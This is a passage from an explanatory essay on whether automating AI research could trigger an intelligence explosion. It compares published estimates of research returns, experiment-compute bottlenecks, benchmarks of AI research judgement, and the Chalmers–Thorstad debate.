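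The most recent estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computation. Better efficiency alone isn't enough to cause an explosion, because people still have to do the remaining tasks and can't keep up. Better capability alone isn't enough either, because the same hardware has to cover more tasks without supplying more labour. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both.

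Tadepalli estimates that the computation needed to run AI at a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale is 1.07, which is his figure for efficiency. For capability he gets a ratio of 3.45, partly by assuming that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that AI can't yet do. He derived that share from the lengths of METR's test tasks, which may differ from the lengths of real research tasks.

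Tadepalli also lists two estimates of r by others. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated it at 0.83 for computer chess. In 2025, Eth and Davidson put it between 1 and 4, based on several fields.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
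| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software in general | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Nearly all the ranges include 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

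### How fast would progress accelerate?

The speed of an explosion depends on λ as well as r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gave λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. They calculate that if the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, provided nothing else slowed it.

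A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most discussions of λ assume that extra researchers get in each other's way. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years.

Chan and colleagues list reasons why r could be higher or lower than these estimates. It would be lower on fixed hardware, because computing power grew quickly while researchers collected the data and some algorithmic gains, such as the Transformer's, depend on scale. It could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and because a more capable AI researcher may achieve more than any number of mediocre ones.

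### When experiments need hardware

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and each test uses computing power. If the hardware for experiments doesn't grow, adding AI researchers leaves each one with less computing power, so each addition contributes less to progress.

The simplest way to model this is to split research input into labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K:

R = L^(1−ε) × K^ε

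If K is fixed, only L grows with software efficiency, and r is multiplied by 1 − ε. Ho and Whitfill estimate that ε is about two-thirds, based on the share of research money that AI companies spend on computing. This divides every estimate of r by three, so even their central value for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. For research in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts labour's share at about 0.7, based on American spending data. Multiplying by 0.7 would lower 1.89 only to about 1.3, but it would still bring an r of 1.2 below 1.

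In this formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. Other formulas limit how far it can do so. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers one in which even unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The next table compares the two formulas with the extreme case in which labour is useless without more hardware. The formula with a limit is assumed to give labour and computing power equal weight.

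| Increase in AI labour | Research input if labour is useless without hardware | Research input with a limit | Research input if ε = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million times | 1 | 24 | 100 |
| unlimited | 1 | 32 | unlimited |

The last two columns are similar up to a thousandfold increase, so data from that range would hardly show whether there is a limit.

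The evidence doesn't yet rule out even the extreme case. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute labour for computing power. They found that labour substitutes easily in their baseline model, but hardly at all when they account for the growing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of leading models. Their data on wages and on the computing power that companies use for research were limited.

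Better software could ease the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many test models of a given quality on the same hardware. K then effectively grows along with L, and r doesn't fall. But this doesn't help if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the latest models. As Chan and colleagues note, more efficient training improves the latest models too, so the test models have to improve to match them.

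The dispute is therefore largely about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most of the measured gain came from innovations that depend on scale. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and might get better at it with more research.

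Davidson and Houlden draw a different conclusion from the importance of large experiments. They reduce r by only a quarter for fixed experimental hardware, from 4 to 3, whereas Ho and Whitfill reduce it by two-thirds. One reason for their smaller reduction is that software kept improving even though AI companies couldn't run more experiments at the scale of their largest models. The companies had bought much more hardware, but those models had grown too. The difference between the two reductions alone determines whether most of the estimates are above or below 1.

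Ho and Whitfill propose settling this by experiment, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would be expensive at the scale of the latest models, which few organisations can afford to train.

### Can AI choose better experiments?

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The study compared 20 models with the best attempt at each problem by 24 human experts. A model that reached an expert's score with half the experimental computing power had a multiplier of 2.

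The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores, however, improved no faster than before, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. Both can be true if scores rise slowly with extra computing power, because matching even a small gain in score would then take much more computing power.

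A doubling every three months is a 16-fold increase each year, which has the same effect as 16 times as much experimental hardware. By comparison, Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year. If the three-month doubling continues, choosing experiments better could make up for a shortage of hardware. But the faster trend covers less than a year, and the confidence interval for its doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months.

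The TasteVal benchmark measures only how much a better model contributes to research input. Estimating r would also require knowing how much software improves when that input doubles. In addition, the models improved partly because developers trained them with more computing power, which wouldn't happen on fixed hardware.

The problems were also fixed in advance, so the benchmark doesn't test the choice of what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and comparing their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Human researchers agree with each other on an estimated 77%. Models may be better or worse at judging other kinds of AI research.

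METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tests more directly whether better AI speeds up people's research. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, and people still did part of the work.

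The equation with R proportional to S applies only once AI does nearly all the research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. They think the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but are probably getting close.

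### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objections

Philosophers have debated the same feedback in terms of intelligence. In 2010 David Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion from the premise that a gain in intelligence always brings an equal percentage gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If the ability to design means the speed at which AI improves, φ + λ equals 1, so r is 1 and growth is exponential. Chalmers thought the true returns were probably higher, since the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing's work led to the computer.

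Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that the example relies on treating intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they were much worse at designing computers.

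Both objections seem right, but they leave open whether the premise is true. A defender can drop the Turing example and appeal instead to measured values of r, which are about AI research itself and don't require a definition of intelligence. But these values cover only a short period, so Thorstad's first objection applies to them too.

Thorstad also doubts that rapid growth can be sustained, because ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up everything else, and physical resources are limited. He argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in intelligence. He thinks the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

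Technology can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Ideas getting harder to find means φ is below 1, but r can still be above 1 if the number of researchers grows fast enough. In Moore's law, Thorstad's main example of falling research productivity, transistors per chip grew by 35% a year while research input grew by only about 6.8%, which implies an r of about 5. Chan and colleagues note that such figures measure input by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, so the value for researchers alone would be lower.

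Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, essentially Amdahl's law, is harder to answer. Tadepalli's model has no fixed limit because AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks, but it leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which is the most likely bottleneck.

The claim about intelligence depends on how one measures intelligence. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon, first published a year after the journal accepted his paper, is a candidate, although task length isn't the same as intelligence.

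Some of the disagreement is about how large the explosion would be. Thorstad argues against growth that continues until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Davidson and Houlden's forecast is more modest. They give a probability of about 60% that better software would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Such a burst could end long before AI reached the level that Thorstad doubts.

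### The same power law at a thousand times the scale

In Kurzweil's equations, knowledge grows in proportion to itself, which corresponds to an r of exactly 1. The newer models use a measured r, and allow for research getting harder and for researchers duplicating each other's work. But their forecasts extend the measured relation far beyond the data.

According to Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, or roughly 13-fold in three years. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's hardware could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers if AI matched their ability and cost no more to run than it does now. An estimate of λ based on a 13-fold increase in staff may not hold for an increase of a thousandfold or more.

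The equation gives absurd results for very large jumps. With infinitely many researchers, it predicts infinite progress instantly, even though some experiments take months and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can achieve at any one time. They think this model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

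Davidson and Houlden let r decline instead. In their model, it falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles and reaches zero when software can't improve further. If that limit is ten orders of magnitude away, an r that starts at 1.2 falls to 1 once software is about 46 times as efficient, after which progress slows. They estimate that the limit is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away, partly by comparing AI training with human learning, and say this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.
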